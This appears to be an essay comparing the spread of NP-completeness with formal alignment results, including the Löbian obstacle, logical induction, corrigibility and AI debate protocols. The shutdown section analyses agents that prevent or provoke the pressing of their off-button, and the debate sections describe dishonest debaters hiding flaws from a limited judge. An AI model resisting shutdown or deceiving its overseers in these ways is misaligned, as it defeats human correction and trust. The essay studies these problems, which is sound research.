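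The *union theorem*, which Edward McCreight and Albert Meyer proved in 1969, is typical of this work. No single time limit in the series n, n², n³ and so on covers every problem in P, but McCreight and Meyer showed that there is a computable limit t(n) such that a problem is solvable within t(n) steps if and only if it is in P. The theorem is rigorous and surprising, but it does not help solve practical problems such as job scheduling.

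Computational Complexity notes that after Cook and Karp, researchers turned from abstract complexity to polynomial time. Like Blum's abstract approach, polynomial time does not depend on the machine, so researchers kept one of the main attractions of his work and gained problems that other people cared about.

### A good chance of an answer

Someone can classify a problem by finding a polynomial-time algorithm for it or by proving it NP-hard. Lageweg and colleagues offered the first person to settle any of their open single-machine problems a bottle of California champagne for an algorithm or a Dutch cheese for a hardness proof.

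Published papers would exaggerate the chance of success, because researchers rarely write up their failures. The scheduling group's figures are more reliable because their program listed every combination of machines, job rules and goals in advance. By 1982 researchers had settled 90% of the 4,536 problem types. Many of those answers followed automatically from others, so the share of separate attempts that succeeded may have been lower. Lawler and colleagues added that nearly all the easier problems had been solved and most of the remaining ones were difficult.

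Researchers who could not find a fast algorithm for a problem therefore had a reason to look for a reduction. Papadimitriou argues that no science outside computer science and mathematical logic has such a systematic way of producing negative results. Other sciences have isolated negative results, such as Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics and Arrow's impossibility theorem in economics.

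These negative results are conditional on P ≠ NP. Without that condition there would have been hardly any, because nobody has proved unconditionally that any of Karp's problems is hard.

Even so, Lawler and colleagues judged that complexity theory had probably done more for combinatorial optimization than any other theoretical development of the 1970s. NP-hardness has also remained a fairly good sign that a problem will be difficult in practice. Johnson wrote in 2012 that researchers rarely find an algorithm for an NP-hard problem that always seems to find the best solution in polynomial time, even on real-world inputs. Concorde, a program for the travelling salesman problem, is one of the great successes of optimization, but its typical running time still seems to grow exponentially with the square root of the number of cities when they are random points in a square.

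### Average-case completeness

If P ≠ NP, an NP-complete problem has hard inputs, but they may be extremely rare. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on almost every input, and programmers care about the inputs they meet in practice. In 1984 Levin proposed a theory of completeness for typical inputs. It had a definition of reduction, a complete problem and obvious uses, but twenty years later researchers had found only a few more complete problems.

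The theory deals with *distributional problems*, which pair a decision problem with a rule for how likely each input is. Even "fast on average" is hard to define. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *Average-Case Complexity*, consider an algorithm that takes n² steps on every input of n binary digits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the slow one adds only about one step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, the slow input takes 2²ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average, so the same algorithm would be fast on average on one machine and slow on the other.

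Levin's solution was to require slow inputs to be correspondingly rare. In one version of his definition, the chance that the algorithm needs more than T steps must be at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ, for some constant c above zero. Squaring the running time halves c but leaves it above zero, so the definition still holds.

Reductions also need an extra condition, because an ordinary reduction may mostly produce the rare inputs on which an algorithm fails. Levin therefore required that a reduction from A to B produce each input of B at most a polynomial factor more often than that input occurs in B's own distribution.

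Karp's reduction from formulas to networks breaks this rule if the networks are random. Take a formula with 100 clauses and 25 variables, each of which appears 12 times. Its network has 300 points, one for each term, and 44,850 pairs of points. The reduction joins every pair except those whose terms are in the same clause (300 pairs) or contradict each other (at most 25 × 36 = 900 pairs), so it joins more than 97% of them. In a random network, where each pair has a 50% chance of being joined, the chance of joining that many is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An algorithm could therefore fail on every network that the reduction produces and still work very well on random ones.

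Levin and Venkatesan, in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem*, attribute the difficulty of average-case reductions to gadgets, which hardly ever occur in typical inputs. Ordinary reductions are easier to invent because authors can build whatever gadgets they need, whereas an average-case reduction has to use structures that random inputs already contain.

The standard complete problem gets around this because its input includes a program. The input consists of a checker, some data and a time limit, and the question is whether any proof makes the checker accept in time. A reduction from another problem recodes that problem's inputs so that likely ones get short codes, as file compression does. An input that occurs once in 1,024 times gets a code of at most 11 binary digits. Coin tosses produce any particular 11-digit code once in 2,048 times, so the code is about as common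 among random strings as the original input was. The checker starts by decoding the data. This works only because the checker can be any program, and a network or a list of clauses has no obvious place for a decoder.

Levin and Venkatesan found a complete problem about random networks. The task is to colour the arrows of a network with three colours, leaving a given number blank, so that only permitted patterns appear among any three points. The permitted patterns and the number of blanks are also random.

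Their reduction hides a grid, much like Cook's, inside the network. It marks and orders the grid's points using a group of about log n points, each with an arrow to every later one. A random network is likely to contain such a group, but nobody knew how to find one in polynomial time, so the reduction plants one. The proof also needs several lemmas about random networks and a carefully chosen small Turing machine, whereas Johnson's proof for bin packing was short enough to explain over lunch. An earlier version of the reduction, from 1988, used 20 colours.

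Until 2006, none of Karp's 21 problems had a version known to be complete in Levin's sense. Livne's *All Natural NPC Problems Have Average-Case Complete Versions* (2006) gave a method that apparently works for every known NP-complete problem. For SAT, the method copies the original input into the formula, writing "x or not x" for each 0 and "y or not y" for each 1. These clauses are always true, so they don't affect the answer, but a program can read the original input back from them. Livne then gives each formula the same probability as the input it contains.

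SAT is a natural problem, but nobody would meet these formulas in practice. Goldreich writes in *Average Case Complexity, Revisited* that the result seems to cast doubt on whether the kind of distribution Levin allowed is a good model of natural ones. Bogdanov and Trevisan, in the 2021 revision of their survey, still described applying the theory to natural problems and distributions as an open question. They compare its state to that of research on approximation before the PCP theorem, which suggests that the theory still lacks a technique it needs.

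### Comparing the cases

Levin's 1973 note makes a third comparison, since it contained much the same theorem as Cook's paper but had little effect.

| Feature | NP-completeness | Blum's theory | Levin's 1973 note | Average-case completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers can check the proofs | Yes | Yes | No proofs printed | Yes, with effort |
| Reductions chain together | Yes | No reductions | Yes | Yes |
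| Hard problems become starting points | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but rarely used |
| Other fields supply problems | Yes | No | Yes, but many specialists distrusted the approach | Yes |
| Effort usually yields an answer | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can use the results | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| No need to settle P versus NP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Blum's theory had rigorous proofs but did not take off, so rigor alone was not enough. Average-case completeness is useful and its reductions can be chained, but it did not take off either. None of the four cases requires settling P versus NP, so that can't explain why only one of them took off. Avoiding the question was still essential, as the lack of unconditional proofs shows.

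The evidence best supports three of the features: a growing choice of starting points, a good chance of getting an answer with modest effort, and a supply of problems that other people already had. Work on approximation grew rapidly once it had a better starting point. Average-case completeness stalled because each new proof was so hard, and Blum's theory offered little to people who already had their own problems to study.

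The 1973 note suggests that printed proofs also matter, and in *Hardness of Search Problems*, Levin calls Cook's paper "much better written". But political obstacles also hindered the note, so it is weak evidence for the importance of printed proofs. Comparing only a few cases cannot cleanly separate the effects of seven features.

### Timing, Karp's reputation and routine papers

Timing and institutional support only partly explain why NP-completeness spread. Cook and Levin found the same theorem independently, which suggests that someone else would soon have found it if they had not. Timing explains the early 1970s well, but not why researchers in nuclear engineering were still writing about NP-completeness 25 years later. Conferences and departments sped up the early work, but they also supported competing subjects, so they don't explain why NP-completeness in particular spread.

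Karp's contribution is harder to discount. His Turing Award citation, on the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's page *Richard Manning Karp*, credits him with introducing "the now standard methodology" for proving problems NP-complete. His knowledge of optimization clearly mattered at the start.

Karp's reputation explains less, because his next project was not taken up as widely. In the mid-1970s he tried to explain why simple methods so often find near-optimal solutions to NP-hard problems, by analysing how they perform on random inputs. He recalls that the work was technically successful but "gained limited traction", because nobody could show that the random inputs were like those in practice. An NP-completeness proof does not depend on which inputs are typical, so that objection does not apply.

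Because reductions were easy to imitate, they also led to papers that added little. Papadimitriou describes one use of NP-completeness as "allegorical", in which an author invents an artificial problem to represent some mathematical concept, then proves it NP-complete to suggest that the concept is "mathematically nasty". Researchers in other fields have used NP-completeness as a metaphor for chaos in dynamical systems and unfairness in economics. Such papers offer little to anyone who needs to compute something. Routine proofs about real problems were more useful, since the scheduling table depended on them.

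The method's popularity also led people to overestimate what a proof of NP-completeness shows. Levin and Venkatesan warn that such a proof can make researchers give up too early on algorithms that would fail only on extremely rare inputs. Some cryptographers trusted NP-complete problems to keep messages secret, until attackers broke ciphers based on the knapsack problem in the early 1980s. Papadimitriou thinks it fortunate that the founders of modern cryptography did not know how little NP-completeness would help them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman announced a coming "revolution in cryptography" in 1976 and gave as one reason the new techniques for proving problems hard, citing Karp's paper.

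## Formal results in agent foundations and who has built on them

In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi wrote that AI alignment, unlike complexity theory, is not paradigmatic in Kuhn's sense. A complexity theorist, he said, can place a new paper without knowing who wrote it, because most papers offer one of a few kinds of result, such as a lower bound, a completeness proof or an algorithm. On the Alignment Forum, a website where much alignment theory appears, Shimi had to guess how a new post fitted in from the author's name and a few keywords.

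Shimi did not want the field to settle on a paradigm too soon. An early shared definition of the problem might be wrong, and a full theory of a basic concept such as agency could take decades. He suggested that authors instead state what kind of AI they have in mind and what they would count as good behaviour.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, takes a more practical lesson from Kuhn. He argues that an approach wins acceptance by solving problems that people with other approaches already consider important, so researchers should find those problems and attack them with their own methods. Karp did roughly this when he applied Cook's theorem to optimization. Kwa is replying to some of his colleagues, who think that people in a preparadigmatic field should put a lot of effort into explaining their own ways of thinking.

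Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, predicts that someone will publish a framework for the field and readers will recognize it as right. He thinks this is largely what happened with Turing machines and Claude Shannon's definition of information. He made the prediction in a published conversation about chaos theory, signed Alex and Elizabeth. When asked whether agent foundations was reducing anyone's confusion yet, he said no.

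The field does have theorems, though, and their later history is a fairer test than anyone's forecast.

### The Löbian obstacle

Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked how a machine could trust an improved version of itself. They considered an agent that acts only after proving, from fixed axioms, that the action is safe. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that uses the same rule and axioms but thinks faster.

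1. The agent must prove in advance that whatever the successor does will be safe.
2. It knows that the successor acts only on proofs of safety. It therefore needs the principle "if the axioms prove that an action is safe, then it is safe".
3. Löb's theorem, from 1955, concerns any statement φ and any axioms strong enough for arithmetic. If the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", they already prove φ itself.
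4. The agent can therefore establish the principle only for actions it can already prove safe one by one, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor.

The agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. This rules out one simple design, an agent that insists on proof and never changes its axioms. It leaves open what happens with agents that act on probabilities, as any realistic machine would.

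In 2015 MIRI's Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, a specialist in proof assistants, used the proof assistant HOL4 to build a partial workaround for the obstacle. It requires a very strong extra axiom about infinite sets. Few people have continued this line of work.

Löb's theorem has been more productive in game theory, where it helps agents trust each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, Levine (2026) explains a 2014 result by Mihály Barász, Paul Christiano and four others about programs that play the game and can read each other's code. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

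By Löb's theorem, two FairBots cooperate with each other. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, so φ is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication, and Löb's theorem then gives a proof of φ. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that the axioms prove only true facts about what programs do.

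Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI, published a version in 2019 for programs that can search only proofs of limited length. Researchers outside MIRI have also worked on the problem. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied programs that simulate each other instead of looking for proofs. In 2026 a group including the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf formalized the theory in Lean, with software that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs, so someone outside the group can check a new case mechanically. But a proof that programs A and B cooperate usually doesn't help show whether A and C do, whereas every new NP-complete problem can be used to prove other problems NP-hard.

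Critch's published proof also had a gap, which an AI model found seven years later, in July 2026, while checking open problems for Levine. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis, and a version of the theorem now has a Lean proof. Nobody has yet worked out how high the programs' limit on proof length must be to guarantee that two copies cooperate.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory can't describe someone who is unsure about mathematics, because it requires anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, such as the 87,653rd digit of π. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method for assigning sensible probabilities to statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

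"Logical Induction" treats each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement on a given day is that day's share price. Meanwhile, a slow process lists more and more theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

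If the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grows, a trader can sell one share of each statement. About one digit in ten appears to be a 7, so the trader collects 30 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average, and the total profit grows without limit. A logical inductor must therefore bring the price to about 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better.

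The algorithm that achieves this lists all polynomial-time traders and combines them into one, giving each a small budget. Every day it looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The method resembles Levin's optimal search and is impractical for much the same reason. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm's guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and it does not choose actions.

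The theorem shows that one computable method can have many desirable properties at once. For instance, its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Such trust is a form of the self-trust that an agent relying on proof cannot have, because of Löb's theorem.

Logical induction also came with a technique that others could copy. A researcher can prove that logical inductors have some new property by assuming that the prices violate it forever and describing a fast trader that would profit. Readers can check such an argument much as they check a reduction. But the result is another theorem about logical inductors, so the technique is of little use to people with a problem of their own to solve. The diagonal arguments of the 1960s were limited in the same way, since they mostly produced more theorems about time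 limits.

A modest amount of work has followed. The original group published a short version for a conference on rationality and knowledge, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017). In the same year, Vanessa Kosoy adapted the betting idea behind logical induction to forecasting with incomplete models. In 2023, Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Conitzer extended it to choosing actions. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites logical induction, Kosoy's paper and three papers on *reflective oracles*, another idea from MIRI. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it, and answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how several learning agents can model one another, proves that a related kind of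 oracle exists. The proof uses a fixed point between the oracle's answers and the predictions that depend on them.

Three philosophers, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), worked on nearly the same question in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* without citing the 2016 paper on logical induction. They proved that no computable probability function over arithmetic can both give every theorem probability 1 and add up correctly for incompatible statements. The best possible is a function that a computer approaches in the limit, with no way to tell how close it is. They write that they are "still unsure how to define a computable probability function" that learns logically. A logical inductor is a natural candidate, because its daily prices are computable and the prices it approaches meet both conditions. It still has the weakness they complain of, since nobody knows how close its prices are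 to their limits on a given day.

### Corrigibility and shutdown

In 2015 Nate Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. They called an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, and narrowed the question to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. It should neither prevent people from pressing the button nor cause them to press it, and any successors it builds should also obey the button.

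Suppose an agent values carrying on at 100 and shutting down at 60. It will try to keep people away from its shutdown button. If it values shutting down at 140 instead, it will try to get someone to press the button. Armstrong proposed adding a correction to make the two values equal. In the first case, the correction adds 40 points for shutting down, so both outcomes are worth 100 and the agent has no reason to influence the choice.

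But an indifferent agent has no reason to protect the button either. If it can gain a single point by using the button's wiring for spare parts, it will. For the same reason, it may build a successor without a button if that takes slightly fewer resources. The 2015 paper thus showed that an obvious fix meets some of the requirements but not others. It did not prove that no agent can meet them all.

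In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley generalized the difficulty with three theorems about agents whose preferences satisfy some innocent-looking conditions. Such agents will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even if that means giving up something else they value, and more patient agents will give up more. One way to avoid this is to drop the condition that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Thornley proposed agents with no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, and he and several colleagues trained small agents in simple grid worlds to behave roughly like this.

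Machine-learning researchers have worked on the problem too. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong proved in 2016 that, under certain conditions, a standard learning algorithm does not learn to avoid interruptions. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley modelled a robot that has a reason to let its owner switch it off because it is unsure what the owner wants.

By Kwa's standard, this problem is the field's most successful product, because people who use different methods agree that it matters. However, researchers have taken up the question more than any theorem. They choose different models of the agent and different definitions of good shutdown behaviour, so a solution in one model seldom carries over to another. The negative results are useful to others because they show which assumption has to be given up.

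### Finite factored sets

Scott Garrabrant's theory of *finite factored sets*, from 2021, is about inferring the order of events from statistics. Suppose two variables, x and y, are each 0 or 1, with these probabilities:

| | y = 0 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1% | 9% |
| x = 1 | 81% | 9% |

The variables x and y are related, but we can't tell from the correlation alone which came first. They differ in 9 of the 10 cases where x is 0 and in 81 of the 90 cases where x is 1, which is 90% in both groups. So whether they differ is independent of x, but not of y. It looks as if x came first and y was then produced by a separate random step that had a 90% chance of flipping x.

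Garrabrant made precise what it means for one variable to come before another by describing the possible outcomes as combinations of independent choices, called factors. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and x comes before y if x's history is part of y's. The main theorem is that the histories of two variables share no factor exactly when the variables are independent however probabilities are assigned to the separate factors. A more general version covers independence once a third variable is known. To infer an order from real data, one must also assume that the independence in the data is not a coincidence. The original theory covers only finitely many outcomes.

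This theory does for variables like "whether x and y differ" what the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams do for variables chosen beforehand. In 2024 Garrabrant and five co-authors, including the complexity theorist Holger Dell, extended it beyond the finite case. Anyone can check a new example, as with the table above. But researchers who infer causes from data already had Pearl's methods, and few have adopted the new theory.

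### Natural latents and infra-Bayesianism

John Wentworth and David Lorell use *natural latents* to study when two minds must share a concept. If two cameras photograph the same traffic light, the light's colour is a natural latent of the two photographs because either photograph alone is enough to determine the colour, and once the colour is known, neither photograph gives any more information about the other.

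Suppose two AI systems make identical predictions about the photographs, but each explains them with its own hidden variable. If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. The proof of the exact case is short. The second system's variable can be calculated from either photograph alone. Given the first system's variable, the photographs are independent, so the two calculations are too. But they always give the same result, which is possible only if that result can't vary once the first system's variable is known. The first variable therefore determines the second, and the same argument works in reverse.

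The theorem also has an approximate version, which real systems would need. These translations can be chained from one system to the next, though the errors add up. The theorem does not guarantee that a natural latent exists, and in many situations none does. Levine presents the theorem to mathematicians as a "first answer" to whether an alien mind could divide the world into concepts that ours cannot express. He mentions Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation* as another approach to the same question. Both approaches are recent, and nearly all the work on them comes from people close to their authors.

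Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism*, developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, deals with an agent whose world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. Each hypothesis allows a range of probabilities, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome. In 2025 Appel and Kosoy proved bounds on how much such an agent loses while it is learning, by generalizing a framework that mainstream learning theorists already used. This makes the work easier for outsiders to judge, but Kosoy and Appel are still the main contributors.

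### Counting papers and problems

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the year's papers by research agenda. Its *Theory* page lists ten papers for agent foundations, ten for natural abstractions (the agenda behind natural latents), nine for corrigibility, six for Kosoy's agenda and four for "tiling agents", the problem of agents that build successors. For comparison, the review lists 44 papers for sparse coding, a technique for finding concepts inside trained neural networks.

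These numbers are small, but few people work in the field. The reviewers estimate that three people work full-time on Kosoy's agenda and between one and ten on natural abstractions, compared with 50 to 100 on sparse coding. Output per person may be no lower in theoretical work. Around the end of 2021, Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly active agent foundations researchers over the previous decade.

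The counts cannot show who built on earlier results, because they cover only one year and record a paper's subject but not whether it uses an earlier theorem. The reviewers, who are not specialists in most of the topics, spent about two hours on each entry. They found papers partly by searching for the word "alignment", which would miss many relevant articles in logic, game theory or philosophy. Reference lists give better evidence of influence, though a paper may cite another only as a courtesy.

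Four questions suggested by the history of NP-completeness are more revealing.

| Result | Can a stranger check a new case? | Do results chain? | Is there a stock of accepted problems? | Do partial results help others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löb's theorem in games between programs | Yes, sometimes by computer | Rarely | A small one | Yes, within the topic |
| Logical induction | Yes | Yes, mostly to more theorems about logical inductors | Mainly its authors' own list | Yes, in related theories |
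| Shutdown theorems | Yes, once the model is fixed | Rarely | One widely shared problem | Yes, by ruling out designs |
| Finite factored sets | Yes | Little so far | No | Little so far |
| Natural latents | Yes | Yes, with growing errors | No | Little so far |

All five pass the first test. Blum's abstract theory also passed it, but did not attract people who had other problems to solve. The column on accepted problems is the weakest. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes a list of core problems, adapted from one researcher's 2023 list, and counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address corrigibility. But it calls the list "noncanonical", and the entries are broad worries, far less definite than whether bin packing has a fast algorithm.

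Levine is trying to supply more definite problems. In July 2026 an AI model wrote about 200 pages of open problems for him in one night. A second model checked whether they were open, well posed and relevant, and those that passed became the starting list for a public collection. A companion site posts verdicts on submitted solutions and collects machine-checked proofs. The project could make it much easier for strangers to contribute. It also reverses the order of events in the 1970s, when people in scheduling and network design had wanted answers for years before anyone offered them a method.

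### Whether definitions have to come first

Altair argues that a shortage of results is normal at this stage. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, from 2023, he set out to define optimization and agency formally, test the definitions on examples such as a ball rolling downhill, a bottle cap and biological evolution, and only then prove theorems. After more than a year he had no notable results, a position he compared to the start of a doctorate. In a later essay, *Agent foundations*, he likens the field to the theory of computation, which people could have worked out in Charles Babbage's day without knowing about transistors. He runs no experiments because he thinks existing AI models do not display the kind of agency he wants to understand.

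Several readers of *Agent foundations* disagreed. One objected that humans and current AI models are both available for testing, and that a theory that explains neither is unlikely to be right about future machines. The same reader suspected that computation is unusually easy to formalize, so success there is little evidence about agency. Another compared the field to string theory, which critics accuse of avoiding testable predictions. Altair replied that he wants a theory that makes predictions about real systems, but after more than three years did not yet have one to test.

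After years of research, none of the five lines of work has a known use in training or checking a deployed AI system. In 2024 MIRI, which had employed many of these researchers, parted with its agent foundations team and focused on policy and public communication.

The history of computing only partly supports Altair's view. Definitions did come first in complexity theory, since Cobham and Edmonds singled out polynomial time several years before Cook's theorem. But Edmonds needed the definition to explain what was good about an algorithm he already had. Turing, as another reader pointed out, was working on David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure can decide every statement of logic. Turing's definition was convincing partly because it answered that question. Altair had suggested, though he said he was not very confident, that Turing was trying to build better computers.

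Altair's list of questions includes whether anything able to succeed in a wide range of worlds must build a model of the world it is in. He wanted a proof that it must, and in 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind partly answered the question by proving a version of this claim, which Levine describes. They consider an agent with a known goal that is told how its environment has been altered and chooses nearly the best action each time. An observer can vary the alterations, note where the agent switches actions, and from this work out an approximate causal model of everything relevant to the goal. The model is more accurate for agents that perform better.

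The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not change the variables that affect its score, so it does not cover long plans. A 2025 follow-up with David Abel covers agents that pursue goals in several steps. The 2024 proof uses Pearl's causal diagrams and none of MIRI's theorems. Levine has posed the next step as an open problem with a definite answer: how many experiments an observer needs if each one reveals only one action.

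## Alignment research that uses complexity theory directly

In a second 2021 essay, Adam Shimi argued that alignment researchers should borrow ways of reasoning from theoretical computer science. Alignment is partly about AI systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers cannot simply test a solution. Complexity theorists are used to this problem, because a statement about every possible algorithm covers algorithms that nobody has written.

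One of Shimi's examples uses the logic of reductions. People often reward an AI for a measurable stand-in for what they want, and strong optimization tends to make the two diverge. Some critics object that human wishes keep changing, so the stand-in has no fixed goal to diverge from. Shimi replies that a changing goal is harder to meet than a fixed one, so if the fixed case is hard, the changing case is too. The orthogonality thesis, another example, holds that a highly competent AI could have almost any goal. Shimi compares it to the oracle results on P versus NP because it shows that a popular line of argument, from competence to good values, cannot succeed by itself.

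These are only analogies. Nobody has translated the fixed-target problem into the moving-target one and proved that the answers match, and Shimi admits that people dispute which is harder. Research on AI debate, by contrast, has produced theorems about complexity classes.

### A debate before a limited judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train an AI to answer questions when people can't check the answers. Two AI systems argue in short statements, a human decides who wins, and training rewards each system for winning.

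Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. Alice speaks, Bob replies, and Alice speaks again. On each turn, the speaker chooses between two statements, 0 and 1. The table shows who wins each of the eight possible debates.

| Alice's opening | Bob's reply | Winner if Alice ends with 0 | Winner if Alice ends with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bob | Alice |
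| 0 | 1 | Alice | Bob |
| 1 | 0 | Alice | Alice |
| 1 | 1 | Bob | Bob |

If Alice opens with 1, Bob can reply with 1 and win whatever Alice says next. If the opening is 0, Alice can win by answering Bob's reply with the opposite digit. Alice therefore has a winning strategy, so the answer is yes. Working this out requires looking at all eight possible debates, but if both sides play perfectly, the judge can learn the answer from who wins a single debate. With 100 statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible debates, but the judge still hears only 100 statements.

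Irving and colleagues proved that, for any problem in PSPACE, two AIs debating perfectly before a suitable polynomial-time judge will produce the right answer. The proof takes only a few lines because Stockmeyer and Meyer's PSPACE-complete formulas can already be read as a game, in which one debater chooses the values of the "there exists" variables and the other chooses the values of the "for every" variables. Without a debate, a polynomial-time judge checking a single AI's answer can handle only problems in NP.

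Counting primes is a more concrete example. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice says seven. She must split the total, so she claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half, and Alice splits that too. After four splits, she is claiming that 15 is prime. The judge only has to add a few numbers and check the last claim. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, 100 splits are enough.

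A single AI can also convince a polynomial-time judge of any answer in PSPACE, using an interactive proof. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that this result fails when the computation can consult an oracle. Human judgement has to be treated as an oracle, since nobody can write out its code. The debate theorem holds for every oracle, so it still applies when the computation consults human judgement.

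### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Bob wins the prime-counting debate because he knows which half of Alice's claim is false. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which guarantees that he knows this. But when people debated physics questions before human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a mistake that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

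They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests show that it is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could find the factors by repeatedly halving the search range. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge may be unable to tell the flawed argument from the correct one.

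Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone, because a proof that the test works looks quite different from a list of ranges without factors. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Some honest ones had around 30 steps with less than half of the argument filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

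They concluded that the original hope had been "overly optimistic". If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate is little better than having a single AI show its work, because the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class that is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins.

### Doubly efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest AI with limited computing power can win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They prove that for a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgement, the honest debater needs only about T × log T steps. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is.

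Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. This works because, as in Cook's grid, each step depends on only a few earlier ones. The judge can also question copies of a debater that have not seen the rest of the debate, which makes it harder for the debater to keep a lie consistent.

Another version allows human answers to vary at random. It assumes that small shifts in the probabilities of those answers change the probability of the final result by at most K times as much. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires tens of millions of answers to a single question, though a tighter analysis could probably reduce that number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalized this theorem in Lean.

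The protocol avoids obfuscation by making Alice spell out the complete argument in steps that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into smaller ones to keep arguments short, but gives Bob an easier task. He only estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

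Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice cannot reliably point to an estimate that is badly wrong, so hiding the flaw no longer helps her.

Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument that fails if any one of its claims is false. The theorem therefore assumes that Alice can find a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the smaller claims rarely change the conclusion. Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim. An honest Alice then does well against any Bob. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can win on average without vastly more computing power. But Bob's work grows with 2³𐞥, where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small.

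The first version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability was incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error and became coauthors of the paper.

### Sensitivity and the limits of debate

The corrected theorem still guaranteed success only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy still depended on Alice's. In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen removed both weaknesses. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does.

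Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a conclusion, and lists 66 that do. If no majority really supports it, at least 17 of the 66 are mistakes, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding a mistake. If Alice lists only 50 studies, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it is one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to single mistakes, in which case Alice loses.

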